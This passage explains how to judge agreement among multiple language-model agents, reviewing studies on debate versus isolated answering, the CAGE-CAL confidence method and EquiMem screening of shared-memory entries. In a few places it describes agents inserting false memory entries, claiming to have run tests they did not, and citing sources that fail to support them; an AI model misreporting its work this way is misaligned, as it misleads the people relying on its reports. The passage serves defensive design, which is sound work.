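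Having agents record their answers privately before they confer works only if they have different information. Five agents that have all read the same note will record the same answer. But if one of them has also seen the backup fail, it will record the failure before the other four, who are confident, can persuade it not to.

Keeping agents apart permanently would also block useful corrections. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agents with and without communication. The 20 agents came from pairing each of four small open-weight models with five prompt styles. In debate, every agent saw all the others' answers and could revise its own. In a hub arrangement, one agent saw all the others' answers, while the rest saw only their own.

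The table gives the percentage of answers that differed from a run with no communication at all.

| Test | Right became wrong: hub | Right became wrong: debate | Wrong became right: hub | Wrong became right: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.3 | 5.4 | 15.9 | 39.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 23.1 | 25.6 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 17.1 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 20.2 |
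| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 13.3 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 28.7 |

In Huang and colleagues' tests, isolating the agents would have prevented more corrections than errors. Debate turned wrong answers right between 5 and 30 percentage points more often than the hub did, and turned right answers wrong at most 2.5 points more often. Huang and colleagues present the answers that went wrong as harm done by communication, but the hub results suggest that they may instead reflect chance differences between runs, which also appear when a model reconsiders without peers. All but one of the hub's agents answered without seeing other agents' answers, so chance must account for most of the changes there.

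A chain, in which each agent saw the answers of everyone before it, did worse than the hub on the misconceptions. In the chain, 31.7% of right answers became wrong, 8.6 percentage points more than with the hub.

An agent could answer these questions by thinking harder, but it can't determine the state of a backup job that way. If the release agents have only the note, discussion can correct little, so keeping them apart does little harm. If one of them has run the backup, the others need to hear about it. Recording answers before sharing them works in both cases, though it adds a step.

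### Correcting confidence for communication

The comparison between communicating and separate agents is also the basis of CAGE-CAL, the method that Huang and colleagues propose for estimating how likely a group's answer is to be right. It works in four steps:

1. The agents answer a question after communicating, and the most common answer becomes the group's answer.
2. The same agents answer the question in a separate run without communicating.
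3. For each run, software builds a graph with the agents as points. Links represent who saw whose answers and how often two agents were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The software also groups agents that share a model family, a style of prompt or an answer.
4. A neural network compares the two graphs and outputs the probability that the group's answer is right.

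The researchers trained the network on questions with known answers. The table gives its average results across five tests and five communication patterns. Calibration error is expected calibration error, in percentage points. The last column is AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

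| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that agree | 18.04 | 72.80 |
| The same share, rescaled using known answers | 6.98 | 72.58 |
| Network, communicating run only | 6.97 | 81.25 |
| Network, both runs | 6.78 | 81.89 |
| Full CAGE-CAL | 5.56 | 83.61 |

Simple rescaling removed most of the calibration error. It can correct a group that is generally overconfident, but it can't distinguish a reliable 80% majority from an unreliable one. The network distinguishes them better, so its AUROC is about nine points higher. Adding the separate run, the idea that gives the method its name, raised the AUROC by only 0.64 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the gain came from information about how the agents depend on one another.

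CAGE-CAL performed well on communication patterns it hadn't been trained on, with a calibration error of 6.56 and an AUROC of 82.21. It can also raise confidence when agents work separately and the wrong ones give many different answers, because a modest majority is then more reliable than its size suggests.

The method requires running the whole group twice and having a set of similar questions with known answers, which a release team may lack. A more serious problem is that an outdated note would affect both runs. If all five agents read it, they agree whether or not they communicate, so comparing the runs shows no effect of communication to correct for. The network might learn to distrust such agreement from past cases in which a shared note was outdated, but Huang and colleagues didn't test any shared record.

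### Screening updates to shared memory

*EquiMem* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to decide how far to trust each new entry in a shared memory. The paper calls this calibration, but the method scores entries and doesn't compare stated confidence with accuracy. It uses no votes or model opinions, which prevents confident agents from talking the others into accepting an error.

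When an agent proposes an entry for a memory that uses similarity search, the software calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The detection score is low if the entry would sit close to an unusually large number of existing ones, and so turn up in many searches. For the alignment score, the software picks one search that each of the other agents was already going to make and compares the top results with and without the new entry. The score is low if the entry would change them a lot. The overall score is

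*ρ* = √(*ρ*<sub>detect</sub> × *ρ*<sub>align</sub>).

The memory accepts the entry if *ρ* is at least the median of recently accepted scores, and entries with higher scores carry more weight in later searches.

In one example, an agent wrongly wrote that Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.* The memory already listed Steven Spielberg as the director, and the new entry would have replaced that fact as the top result in another agent's search. The software rejected the entry because its scores of 0.31 and 0.18 gave a combined score of 0.24, below the threshold of 0.52.

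EquiMem did better than every competing safeguard in every combination of test, memory store and agent software that Meng and colleagues tried. On one set of questions that require several facts, accuracy was 33.6% with no safeguard, 44.5% with the best alternative and 56.1% with EquiMem. With six agents, EquiMem increased running time by 3.2% to 3.7%, while having a language model review each entry increased it by more than 50%.

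Meng and colleagues also describe where the method fails. When the memory is almost empty, there is nothing to compare a new entry with, so a false entry can get a perfect score. It also fails when most agents share an error. In one case, four of five agents wrongly assumed that someone's new job was in New York. Their searches reflected the assumption, and the software accepted the false entry with a score of 0.70.

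The method may protect outdated records. In another of the paper's examples, the memory contains a record that Alice moved to Boston. An agent guesses that she works in San Francisco, and the software rejects the entry because it would displace the one about Boston. But the scores depend only on the text, the memory and the other agents' searches, so the entry would have received the same score if Alice really had moved to San Francisco. The software could also reject "Backup job broken" if the memory were full of confirmations that the job works. This is an inference from how the method works, not a test result, because the paper's analysis of failures doesn't include outdated records.

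A team could reduce the risk by letting entries with a newer, direct observation bypass the comparison. It would then have to verify that the observation was real, or an agent could insert a falsehood by claiming to have run a test that it hadn't. Teams face the same trade-off between trust and scepticism with a lone dissenter.

### Signs that agreement comes from one source

If a release manager can't reliably tell where the information in the board's posts came from, they can still look for signs that the posts share a source, such as repeated phrases, identical confidence levels, or a lack of new observations.

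Shared wording was a poor sign of a shared source in Bara's experiment. A program that grouped reports by their written reasoning wrongly merged 62% of the pairs that came from different sources but shared a style, and wrongly split 85% of the pairs that came from one source but differed in style. At every similarity threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher. The experiment was deliberately hard, because Bara replaced the agents' own reasoning with set templates. Matching phrases may be more informative in everyday posts, especially if they are unusual or repeat the same mistake.

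Bara didn't test the other two signs. Identical confidence is probably weak evidence of a shared source. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, most confidence figures were exactly 100 before any exchange, so agents with separate evidence would often have matched by chance. Copies of one report can also come with different figures, because models choose their words partly at random.

A message that reports no new observation most clearly falls short of the definition of independent confirmation. An agent could have written "Confirmed, all good" whether or not the job had broken. "Restored Tuesday night's backup to the test server at 09:12, all files present" would have been hard to write truthfully if the job had failed on Tuesday. It also identifies a specific restore that the manager can look up. She should check it, because an agent may cite a source that doesn't support its claim. The log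 of the 09:12 restore may show an error, or there may be no log at all. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) records "cited" and "supported" separately to mark this gap.
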